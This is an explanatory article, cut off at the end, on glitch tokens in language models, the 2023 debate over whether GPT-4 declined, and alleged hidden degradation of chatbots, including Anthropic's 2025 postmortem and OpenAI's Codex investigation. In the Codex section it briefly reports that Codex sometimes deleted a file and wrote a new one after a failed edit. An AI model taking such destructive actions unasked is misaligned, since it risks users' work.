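Land and Bartolo first converted every token in each tokenizer to text and ran the text back through the tokenizer. If a different token came out, ordinary text could never produce the original one. Over 1,400 emoji tokens in Cohere's own Command R models were unreachable for this reason. Land and Bartolo set such tokens aside, along with tokens that hold only part of a character, because neither kind suited their automatic prompts.

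They then calculated an indicator of under-training for each remaining token. A model uses an input embedding to read a token and an output embedding to score it as a possible next token. A tied model uses the same list of numbers for both purposes, while an untied model has two separate lists for each token.

The output embedding changes even if the token never appears. The model sums up the text so far in a vector h and gives token i the score e_i · h, which means multiplying the output embedding e_i by h number by number and adding the results. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the embedding by

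change in e_i = −η × (p_i − y_i) × h

Here η is the step size, p_i is the probability the model gave to token i, and y_i is 1 if token i really came next and 0 if it didn't. For an unused token, y_i is always 0, so every step pushes its embedding away from h. All unused tokens get similar pushes and end up pointing in roughly the same direction. For a tied model, Land and Bartolo therefore took some tokens they knew to be unused, such as blank placeholders, averaged their output embeddings to get a reference vector u, and measured how far each token's direction was from it:

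indicator for token i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (|e_i| × |u|)

This is the cosine distance. It is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

In an untied model, training never usefully updates an unused token's input embedding x_i, but many developers apply weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, an embedding that nothing else changes keeps less than 1% of its length after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting value, which is usually small. So the indicator for an untied model is just the length of the input embedding:

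indicator for token i = |x_i| = √(x_i1² + x_i2² + …)

In both cases, a low value suggests under-training. The difference between tied and untied models may also help explain why the odd tokens lay far from the center in GPT2-xl, which is tied, but close to it in GPT-J, which is untied.

In an invented vocabulary, each embedding has two numbers. Two blank placeholders have the output embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), so u is (3, 0).

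| Token | Embedding in a tied model | Cosine distance from u | Input embedding in an untied model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " QuietMoth77" | (12, 5) | 0.08 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 |
| " violin" | (3, 4) | 0.40 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| " the" | (−3, 4) | 1.60 | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.5 |

The username ranks as the most suspicious token in both models. In the tied model, it has the longest embedding of the three, but only the embedding's direction affects the ranking.

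The ranking doesn't show where under-training stops, so Land and Bartolo prompted each model with the 2% of tokens that had the lowest indicators. Each of their three prompts, such as a long list of identical inputs and outputs, would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on all three.

### Same vocabulary, different training text

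Every model had some confirmed tokens, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. These are some of the counts:

| Model | Tokenizer | Tokens tested | Tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 | 639 | 20 |
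| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 5,117 | 800 |

The GPT-NeoX rows are the best test of the idea that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. EleutherAI built that tokenizer on the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained GPT-NeoX and Pythia on it too. Both models have very few confirmed tokens, and the examples, such as "FFIRMED" and " affidav", look like fragments of longer words, which can go unused even without a mismatch. OLMo has the same tokenizer but different training text, and it has more than ten times as many confirmed tokens. Model size can't explain the difference, because Pythia is about as large as OLMo.

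Models that use the GPT-2 tokenizer show a similar pattern. GPT-J's training text was less like the text used to build the tokenizer, and GPT-J has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, possibly because it appeared often enough in GPT-2's training text for the model to repeat it under these prompts.

The Allen Institute for AI, which made OLMo, gave Land and Bartolo a count of how often each token occurred in its training text. The indicators followed these counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo then ran the repetition prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens in OLMo's vocabulary, not just the most suspicious 2%. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens, 175 failed (the paper's overall table has 178). Of the other 48,582, 16 failed, or about one in 3,000. These results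 are strong evidence for the explanation, at least in OLMo and with this strict test.

The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, had published the text used to build its tokenizer. Land and Bartolo could therefore look up where its strange tokens came from, whereas outsiders could not directly see the source of " SolidGoldMagikarp". They found that a single file had been enough to put a string into the vocabulary. Several long tokens came from one document that repeated a string of fake Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, including the Swiss German "Ostschwizertütsch", came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game.

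The training text doesn't explain every difference in the table. Gemma 2B and 7B share a vocabulary, but the smaller model has four times as many confirmed tokens. It may have had less training on them, or it may be worse at copying unfamiliar tokens.

### Searches that start from failures

Other researchers began with tokens that models handled badly and looked for what those tokens had in common. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if a model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 across three tokenizers.

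They sorted these tokens into five types by appearance:

| Type | Example | Share in GPT-4 | Share in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words run together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 3% | 20% |
| Letters that form no word | "davidjl" | 6% | 27% |
| No letters at all | "}}^" | 48% | 5% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | "\GeneratedValue" | 35% | 2% |
| Characters outside basic English text | "réalis" | 8% | 46% |

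They also sorted the failures into misspellings, admissions that the model couldn't do the task, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it produced random characters 72% of the time.

These types classify tokens by what they look like, not by why the model fails on them. Some of the examples can't be under-trained tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", and Llama 2 gave the length of "Bitmap" as seven characters. GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur also counted as a glitch.

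Li and colleagues' frequency figures also count against under-training as the general cause. The glitch tokens they found made up, on average, more than 2% of the text in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. GPT-4's glitch tokens appeared 5.5 million times in one collection of 231 million tokens. Tokens that common in ordinary conversations are unlikely to have been missing from the training text. The Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters also shared only about a third of their glitch tokens, though both use the same tokenizer and training data.

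Li and colleagues built GlitchHunter to find glitch tokens without testing every token. It groups tokens with similar embeddings into clusters, tests a few from each, and searches again within the clusters that contain failures. On eight open models, it found an average of 63% of the glitch tokens. Under-trained tokens would cluster this way, but so would punctuation marks and foreign word endings, because tokens with similar uses have similar embeddings.

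*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used a model's internal activity to find glitch tokens. It asked the model to repeat each token in a random tenth of its vocabulary, recorded the model's intermediate calculations, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell failures from successes. The classifier then checked the remaining tokens. The method found 64% of the glitch tokens in five models. Every token it reported was a true glitch token, but only because a final step made the request again and dropped any token the model repeated correctly.

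In Llama 2, the calculations for glitch tokens differed most from those for normal tokens in the later layers, near the output. This doesn't reveal much about the cause, because a model about to give a wrong answer must differ internally from one about to give the right answer, whatever caused the error.

A third search looks for uncertainty. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, measured how widely a model spread its probabilities when it was about to repeat a token t:

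H(t) = −sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log p(v)

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It is zero if the model is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely. GlitchMiner starts from one token, estimates the entropy for its 32 nearest neighbors, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one that leaves the model most uncertain. A token had to fail under three different prompts to count as a glitch token.

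Wu and colleagues compared GlitchMiner with Land and Bartolo's indicator by using each to select 2,000 tokens from each of ten models. GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model and the indicator 886, while GlitchHunter found only 93. The gap varied by model. The indicator did slightly better in Qwen2.5, with 1,893 against 1,839, but in Llama 2 it found only 186 to GlitchMiner's 532.

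This pattern suggests that there are two kinds of failure. Qwen's vocabulary has thousands of under-trained tokens, so a search for short embeddings keeps finding failures. Llama 2 has few under-trained tokens, and most of its failures involve tokens whose embeddings look normal.

### How many glitch tokens does Llama 2 have?

All four groups tested a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Their counts differ by a factor of more than 300.

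| Study | What counted as a failure | Tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| *Fishing for Magikarp* | Probability below 1% under three repetitive prompts; only 639 tokens tested | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Failure to repeat under three prompts; only 2,000 tokens tested | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | Failure to repeat, spell or count, after worked examples | About 2,300 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure to repeat after one plain request | 6,425 |

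Li and colleagues' figure can be calculated from the number of tokens GlitchHunter found and their share of the total. Land and Bartolo don't specify the chat version that the others used, and a difference in version may explain part of the gap. The wording of the request probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues set only one task, but they gave the model no examples of a correct answer and found almost three times as many failures as Li and colleagues did with three tasks.

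Whether every glitch token is under-trained depends on the test used. Under the strict test, nearly all of them are, judging by OLMo. If one failed request is enough to count as a glitch, most of them probably aren't, since it's hard to believe that Llama 2 barely trained on a fifth of its vocabulary.

The reverse claim, that every under-trained token glitches, is less certain. In OLMo, the tokens with the lowest indicators all failed. But in Jamba, a model with an unusual design, only 6 of the 1,280 most suspicious tokens met the strict test, and it often repeated tokens with a probability close to one. Land and Bartolo also warn that some tokens pass their repetitive prompts but still cause errors in ordinary use.

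In Jamba, a special token that marks the start of a text is also a clear exception in the other direction. It was plainly present in training, but the model gave it a probability of only about one in 100 million when asked to repeat it. Jamba was trained to take that token as input at the beginning of a text and never to output it.

### Spelling the same text with other tokens

If the fault lies in the token, the model should handle the same string correctly when it is spelled with other tokens. ChatGPT's trouble with "rawdownload" suggested this in 2023. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4.

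Tang and colleagues used Li and colleagues' three tasks on every entry in each vocabulary and found failures for 12% to 20% of the entries. The models failed to repeat about 7% to 10% of the entries. These rates are far above Land and Bartolo's, partly because Tang and colleagues required exact answers and included the partial characters that the earlier study had set aside.

One example is "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library. The model described a game about building forts when it received the string as a single token, but identified the library when the string had a space in the middle.

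Tang and colleagues tried to repair each glitch token in three models by undoing its last merge, so that the model received the two pieces from which the tokenizer had built the token. This fixed only 38% to 44% of them. The pieces may be poor tokens themselves, as "GoldMagikarp" was in GPT-J. Removing the merge rule from the tokenizer caused new failures, because the tokenizer builds some normal tokens from glitch tokens. Without "rastructure", for example, it could no longer build "Infrastructure".

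GlitchPatch searches for a better spelling of each glitch token, using any tokens in the vocabulary that passed the tests, without changing the tokenizer. It tries up to eight spellings, chooses one based on the model's behavior on practice questions, and substitutes it whenever the glitch token comes up. On average this fixed 85% of the glitch tokens, or 82% of those that the model had failed to repeat. GlitchProber, which can adjust a model's internal activity, fixed 25% of the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues had reported 50% for it on the five models they tested.

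GlitchPatch's results are good evidence that most of these failures come from the token rather than the string. A lucky choice among eight spellings can't explain much of the effect, since the first spelling alone fixed 72% in Qwen3.8. But the results don't show that the original tokens were under-trained. Shorter tokens also make a word easier to spell and its letters easier to count, even if the model knows the word well. Separating these explanations would require comparing the repair rates for common and rare tokens.

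### Predictions for closed models

Outsiders can't calculate the indicator for a closed model, but if its tokenizer is published, they can use it to find candidate tokens to test. Land and Bartolo put tokens they expected to cause trouble into a list of supposed passwords in a piece of code, then asked closed models to reformat the list and copy each password exactly.

Researchers testing Claude 2 had a tokenizer from Anthropic's software kit but neither the model's weights nor its training text. They looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, such as "TrileptonPatTuple" inside "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokenizer. The Claude 2.1 result strongly supports the idea that such fragments go unused, because the researchers predicted the errors from the vocabulary alone.

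GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer with several open models, so Land and Bartolo could use those models to find candidate glitch tokens. Strings such as " ForCanBeConverted" and "$PostalCodesNL" were under-trained in the open models, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. Some models substituted another string and then failed to distinguish it from the original.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o a new tokenizer with a larger vocabulary in 2024, which removed the old candidate glitch tokens and introduced new ones. Land and Bartolo found tokens that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including " 天天中彩票APP", roughly "win the lottery every day app". They also found a single character that seemed to make the model end its answer. Spam fits the explanation well, since it repeats the same phrases often enough for them to get their own tokens, and a developer would probably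 remove much of it before training. But outsiders haven't seen the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer or train the model, and Land and Bartolo give only a few examples for GPT-4o and don't report how many candidates failed.

The evidence for OpenAI's later models is weaker. The company published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, so anyone can examine their embeddings. Tang and colleagues cite Lennart Finke's 2025 post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* as evidence that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5. That inference holds only to the extent that OpenAI trained gpt-oss and GPT-5 on similar text with a similar vocabulary. For GPT-6, they cite a user's bug report about tokens repeating endlessly. This is weak evidence of a glitch token, because language models can also get stuck repeating ordinary words.

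## Did GPT-4 get worse during 2023?

More than half a year before anyone blamed December for GPT-4's laziness, users were saying that the model had declined. OpenAI had released it on March 14, 2023. In May, behnamoh wrote on the forum Hacker News, in *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, that GPT-4 had become much faster, but that its code had more bugs and its answers less depth. A subscriber complained in *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model now lost track of instructions after 10 to 15 messages instead of 25 to 30.

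The most popular explanation was cost-cutting. Business Insider (2023) reported that Peter Yang, a product lead at the game company Roblox, guessed OpenAI was trying to save money. In *The world's most-powerful AI model suddenly got 'lazier' and 'dumber.'*, Barr described a more specific theory, that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 with several smaller models that were cheaper to run. Users have since made similar accusations against the makers of Claude and Codex.

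OpenAI denied that GPT-4 had gotten worse. Logan Kilpatrick, who worked with the company's outside developers, said in early June that the GPT-4 model in the API hadn't changed since mid-March, but that ChatGPT was "always changing" (The Decoder, *OpenAI comments on reports of GPT-4 performance loss*, 2023). Willison (2023) noted that this kind of assurance covered only the API, while most people were complaining about ChatGPT. On July 13, Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, wrote that each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people who use GPT-4 more heavily start to notice faults they hadn't seen before (Digital Trends, 2023).

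Welinder's hypothesis predicts that a prompt from March, sent again in July, will get an equally good answer. Few users could check, because most hadn't kept their March chats. The blogger Coagulopath, who had been a skeptic, had kept his. When he sent his old questions to ChatGPT again in June, he saw a "striking decline in quality".

That's better evidence than a memory, but he knew which answers were new when he judged them, and he had apparently sent each prompt only once or a few times. On OpenAI's forum, a user offered a puzzle about timing nine minutes with two hourglasses as proof of the decline. GPT-4 failed it, solved it half an hour later, and failed again the next morning. Another user asked for the answer several times in a row and got very different results. People also tend to save the chats that impressed them. If GPT-4 solved a certain kind of puzzle half the time, a user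 who had saved only the successes would see it fail half of those puzzles on a second try, even if the model hadn't changed.

### March against June

The week after Welinder's post, a study seemed to prove the users right. Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley had sent the same questions through the API to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The first version of their study covered primes, sensitive questions, code and visual puzzles, and they added the other tasks later. These are GPT-4's results:

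| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing primes (500 numbers, all prime) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Telling primes from composites (added later) | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (500 questions, added later) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| Sensitive questions answered (100 questions) | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion questions answered (1,506 questions, added later) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
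| Medical licensing exam (added later) | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Visual puzzles (467 puzzles) | 24.6% | 27.2% |

The gaps in most rows are too big to be sampling noise. The researchers also checked for noise directly on the opinion questions, though only with GPT-3.5. Between March and June, 27% of its opinions changed. When they ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% changed for March and 7.0% for June.

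The comparison still couldn't settle the users' complaint. OpenAI released the June snapshots on June 13, weeks after the Hacker News thread, and the people complaining in May were mostly using ChatGPT. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which model ChatGPT was running that month. The study is much more relevant to developers, some of whom disliked the new snapshots immediately. Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) quotes a developer who wrote on June 14 that the new GPT-3.5 was significantly worse in French.

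### Five hundred primes

The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% got most of the attention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

Suppose a model ignores the number completely. It answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, and after an update it answers "composite" 97.6% of the time. If q is the share of primes in the test and a is the share of "prime" answers, then

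expected accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − a)

| Test set | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 500 of each | 50% | 50% |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, of which 11% are prime | 12.9% | 87.1% |

The model could never tell primes from composites, yet its score falls sharply on the first test and rises sharply on the last. Only the balanced test correctly shows no change in ability, because when q is one half, the formula gives 50% for any value of a. To score above 50% on that test, a model has to answer "prime" more often for primes than for composites.

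The original test used only primes, so Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composites in the same range, each the product of two primes, with no factor under 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* reports that GPT-3.5's score on the original primes rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, but that test did not measure arithmetic ability. A participant in *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4* also noticed that the numbers were all prime, and proposed testing 50 primes and 50 composites, each 10 to 50 times.

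Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers to their test in a later version and acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor had reported similar findings. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model would get about the June score by calling every number composite. The March score looks like real ability, which is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's verdict that all the models were "equally awful".

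The new set included composites such as 16,450 and 9,175, which anyone can tell are not prime from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left such numbers out. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in 5 or an even digit. If the new set was half primes and half randomly chosen composites, a person who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score 84%.

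That match doesn't prove that the March model worked this way, but some of its written reasoning suggests that it did little checking beyond the easy cases. For 19,997, it listed the 33 possible prime factors it had to test after 2, then stated that none of them worked without doing any division. For 4,323, it wrote that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 "with a remainder", although 3 × 1,441 is exactly 4,323. So after the update, GPT-4 no longer did some of the easy checks, and its guess for the remaining numbers changed.

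### Happy numbers

Another task in the revised study gives stronger evidence of a decline. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range, such as 3,904 to 3,912. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by adding up the squares of its digits and repeating this with each result. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

The March version scored 83.6% here, which a switch in the default answer can't explain. The right answer varied from zero to four, and the March version got most of the questions right for each common answer. The June version scored 35.2% and answered "one" about 74% of the time. Always answering "one" would have scored about as well, because one was correct for about a third of the questions.

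The researchers had asked both versions to think step by step. The March version wrote an average of 2,163.5 characters, and the June version wrote 10. Without that request, the scores were close, and June's was slightly higher:

| Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Question plus a request to think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

So the request to write out the steps had stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same thing with primes, where the June version answered only yes or no. The study didn't try other wordings on the happy numbers task, so it doesn't show whether the June version could still have counted them if a different prompt had gotten it to write out the steps.

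### Quotation marks and capital letters

The fall in working code was mostly due to formatting. The researchers had asked for code only and sent the replies to LeetCode, a site that runs programs against tests. The June version usually put three backquotes before and after its code, which makes a chat window display it neatly. LeetCode can't run those marks, so the answers failed. A user on OpenAI's forum objected in *GPT has been severely downgraded* that this was no reason to call the code broken, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study hadn't checked whether the code was correct.

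Chen, Zaharia and Zou later removed the extra text and retested the programs. On the retest, GPT-4's score rose from 52% for the March version to 70% for the June version. The gain of nine problems out of 50 has a p-value of about 0.06 if we treat the two runs as independent. This is only weak evidence of an improvement, but it is good evidence against the collapse that the original figures suggested.

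The revised study has the same problem in another test. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 200 scientific abstracts contained numbers, and told it to answer yes or no in square brackets. They report that it followed this instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. But the June version did put its answers in brackets. The researchers counted them as failures because it wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter.

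Formatting could also make the June version look better. On questions that required looking up several facts in Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. The test program accepted only replies in a fixed format, and in the researchers' example, the March version had found the right answer but put it in a format the program couldn't read.

A user in a chat window would hardly notice any of this, but a developer's software that passes GPT-4's output straight to another program would suddenly stop working, even though the code inside the backquotes was better than before.

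### What the model can do and what it does

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that readers had confused capability with behavior. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and its behavior is what it does with the prompt it gets. They argued that capabilities come mostly from the first, expensive stage of training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. The cheaper training that follows, they said, can bring out a capability or suppress it. In October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that there was no evidence GPT-4 had lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to get at it.

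The first half of that is right about the original study. The second half goes further than their tests, since they didn't publish a prompt that restored the March performance. One successful prompt can show that a model still has a capability, but a tester has to try many prompts, and fail with all of them, to show that it is gone. When Gauthier changed the edit format, for example, the November model completed three times as many tasks. Nobody showed that GPT-4 had either kept or lost its capability with happy numbers.

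The other results count against the theory that OpenAI had swapped in a much weaker model, at least in the API. Such a model should do worse on most tasks, however the tester words or formats them. The June version wrote at least as much correct code and solved slightly more visual puzzles, though it scored 4.5 points lower on the medical exam.

OpenAI softened its position on July 20, in an update to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The company said that most of its measures had improved but that performance on some tasks might get worse. It noted that developers could choose a dated snapshot, which it promised not to change, and it extended support for the March versions from September 2023 to at least June 2024. Willison thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off, and he considered the lack of release notes a bigger problem than any decline.

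A change in behavior would explain many of the complaints, including shorter answers, missing reasoning, ignored instructions and replies that began "as an AI" where the March version had given an opinion. It could even explain the most persuasive report of lost ability, *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4*, in which a subscriber described many failed attempts to get GPT-4 to solve math and coding tasks that it had solved before the May update. The subscriber was reusing old prompts, which can stop working when a model's behavior changes. Failures that persisted through many new wordings would have pointed to a loss of capability.

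ChatGPT's token limit could by itself explain why it forgets its instructions after 15 messages. ChatGPT has to fit the conversation within that limit, and it drops the oldest messages when it runs out of room. If OpenAI had lowered the limit, the same model would have started forgetting sooner. Users in *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4* raised this possibility and disagreed about whether the limit was about 4,000 tokens or 8,192. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's tests couldn't detect such a change because they didn't include long conversations in the app.

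## Do companies secretly weaken chatbots when demand is high?

The theory that OpenAI was cutting costs persisted after the argument over GPT-4 ended. In later versions, a company usually has more users than its computers can serve, so it quietly gives them worse answers. Vojtek's Slovak blog post about Google's Gemini, *Všimli ste si to aj vy, alebo Gemini hlúpne?*, presents the usual mechanism as fact, though he ran no test. He writes that providers store each model weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and that automatic routers send easy-looking questions to a smaller model.

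This kind of compression, called quantization, is common. A 4-bit weight takes up a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit weight but has only 16 possible values before scaling, so the model loses some precision. Quantization could therefore explain a decline, but that isn't evidence that Google compressed Gemini after people started using it.

Other users suspect that the company keeps the same model but lets it reason less before it answers. Idealogeek's *Pourquoi les anciennes IA semblent devenir moins bonnes après une nouvelle sortie* describes a third suspicion, that companies degrade old models to push people toward new ones.

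These versions predict different patterns. If a company uses a compressed model only at busy hours, quality should fall and recover every day. If it limits how much the model reasons, the reasoning should get shorter, possibly at all hours. If the decline is tied to a release, it should start around the release date rather than recur at certain times of day. Every version also requires that the company know what it is doing, so showing that the answers got worse is not enough to prove any of them.

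### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse answers. By the end of the month there were enough reports for the company to open an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its serving stack:

| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | From September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
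| Output corruption | August 25 | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, and to Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, probably some to Opus 3, possibly some to Sonnet 4 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) Anthropic didn't explain why short requests did worse there. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally misrouted many more requests. The error affected a far smaller share of requests made to Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

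About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. A rate of 0.8% can affect that many people because each person sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or 30%, chance of having at least one misrouted. The real requests weren't independent, because a server that had answered a user usually got the follow-up messages too. As a result, some people had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

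The output corruption came from misconfigured servers that run on Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. For example, a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in a program.

The compiler fault affected how Claude picks its next token. The system keeps only the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to 0.99 or 0.999, and samples from those. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, had converted some steps to 32 bits.

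As a simplified example, the 16-bit format rounds 0.4012 to about 0.4004. If one step calculates the highest token probability as 0.4012, and the next step keeps only tokens with at least that probability but uses rounded values, the most likely token is thrown away.

Anthropic added a workaround for the mismatch in precision. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a worse fault. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the servers used an approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. For instance, if a closing bracket had a probability of 95% and the method dropped it, the system had to pick from tokens that shared the other 5%. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

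### Why Anthropic's own tests missed them

Anthropic gave several reasons why its standard tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups hadn't caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still be right. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the test results were noisy.

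If misrouted answers scored 20 points lower than normal ones, the average score would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by only 3.2 points even in the worst hour. Detecting a 3.2-point drop takes about 3,400 questions, according to Miller's formula with the same example variances used for BridgeBench. Tests that engineers run on a separate copy of the model never go through the faulty router. Anthropic promised to start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

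So the users were right that Claude had gotten worse, and their reports helped Anthropic find out why. But the company denied the motive that many of them suspected, writing, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." It had already denied intentional degradation on September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, three days before it announced that it had identified the causes. The early denial isn't suspicious in itself, because a company can know what it decided to do without finishing a technical investigation, but nobody outside Anthropic could check it.

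The faults don't look like rationing. Putting Thai characters into English answers saves no computing power, and Anthropic's repair of the compiler fault made its servers slightly less efficient. Server load was still a factor. A change in load balancing made the routing error much worse. The compiler fault depended on batch size, which rises with traffic on many systems, so Claude could have been worse at busy times without anyone intending it. The postmortem doesn't give error rates by hour, which would show whether this happened.

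### OpenAI looks for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints that autumn about Codex, its coding tool. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, users wrote that it kept hanging and had been better in preview than after its full release. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to spend a week proposing possible causes and either ruling out or fixing each one. Tibo reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (October 31, 2025) that they had found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline.

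OpenAI did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware did slightly worse on its tests, so the company removed that hardware. A sampling bug made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When Codex failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote a new one, which was risky if the user interrupted it.

People had also changed how they used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex summarizes it, clears the original and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance falls with each summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions included them. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools. Someone whose projects had grown since September could get worse results from the same model.

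Tibo and colleagues also found that neither the changes to Codex's prompts over the previous two months nor two stray newline characters in each request had made the results worse. They trained statistical models on hourly data to find out what predicted whether users kept using Codex. The inputs included time of day and subscription plan, so this work could have tested the demand theory, but the only result they published from it was some evidence for the hardware problem.

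The investigation missed at least one fault, which a customer later found. According to Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a release on October 1, 2025 introduced a security measure that, on some computers, changed the settings passed to the programs Codex started. Those programs then behaved differently than when the user ran them directly, with no error message. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, with a way to reproduce the problem, and OpenAI fixed it. OpenAI's engineers had compared all the recent versions of Codex, presumably including the faulty ones, but Fitch explains that the problem appeared only with certain setups.

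### One user's 6,852 log files

The largest user investigation concerned Claude Code. In April 2026, the press covered a GitHub complaint that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that the account belonged to Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She analyzed 6,852 session logs, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads or edits a file or runs a program.

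*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same counts and gives the details. Claude wrote it from the logs of Ben Vanik, who was running many Claude sessions at once on four related projects. The logs are extensive, but they come from one person's work. TechRadar reported that Laurenzo said every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, though this is anecdotal.

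One measure was how many files Claude read for each edit it made. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it. Set beside the dates of Anthropic's changes, the weekly figures look like this:

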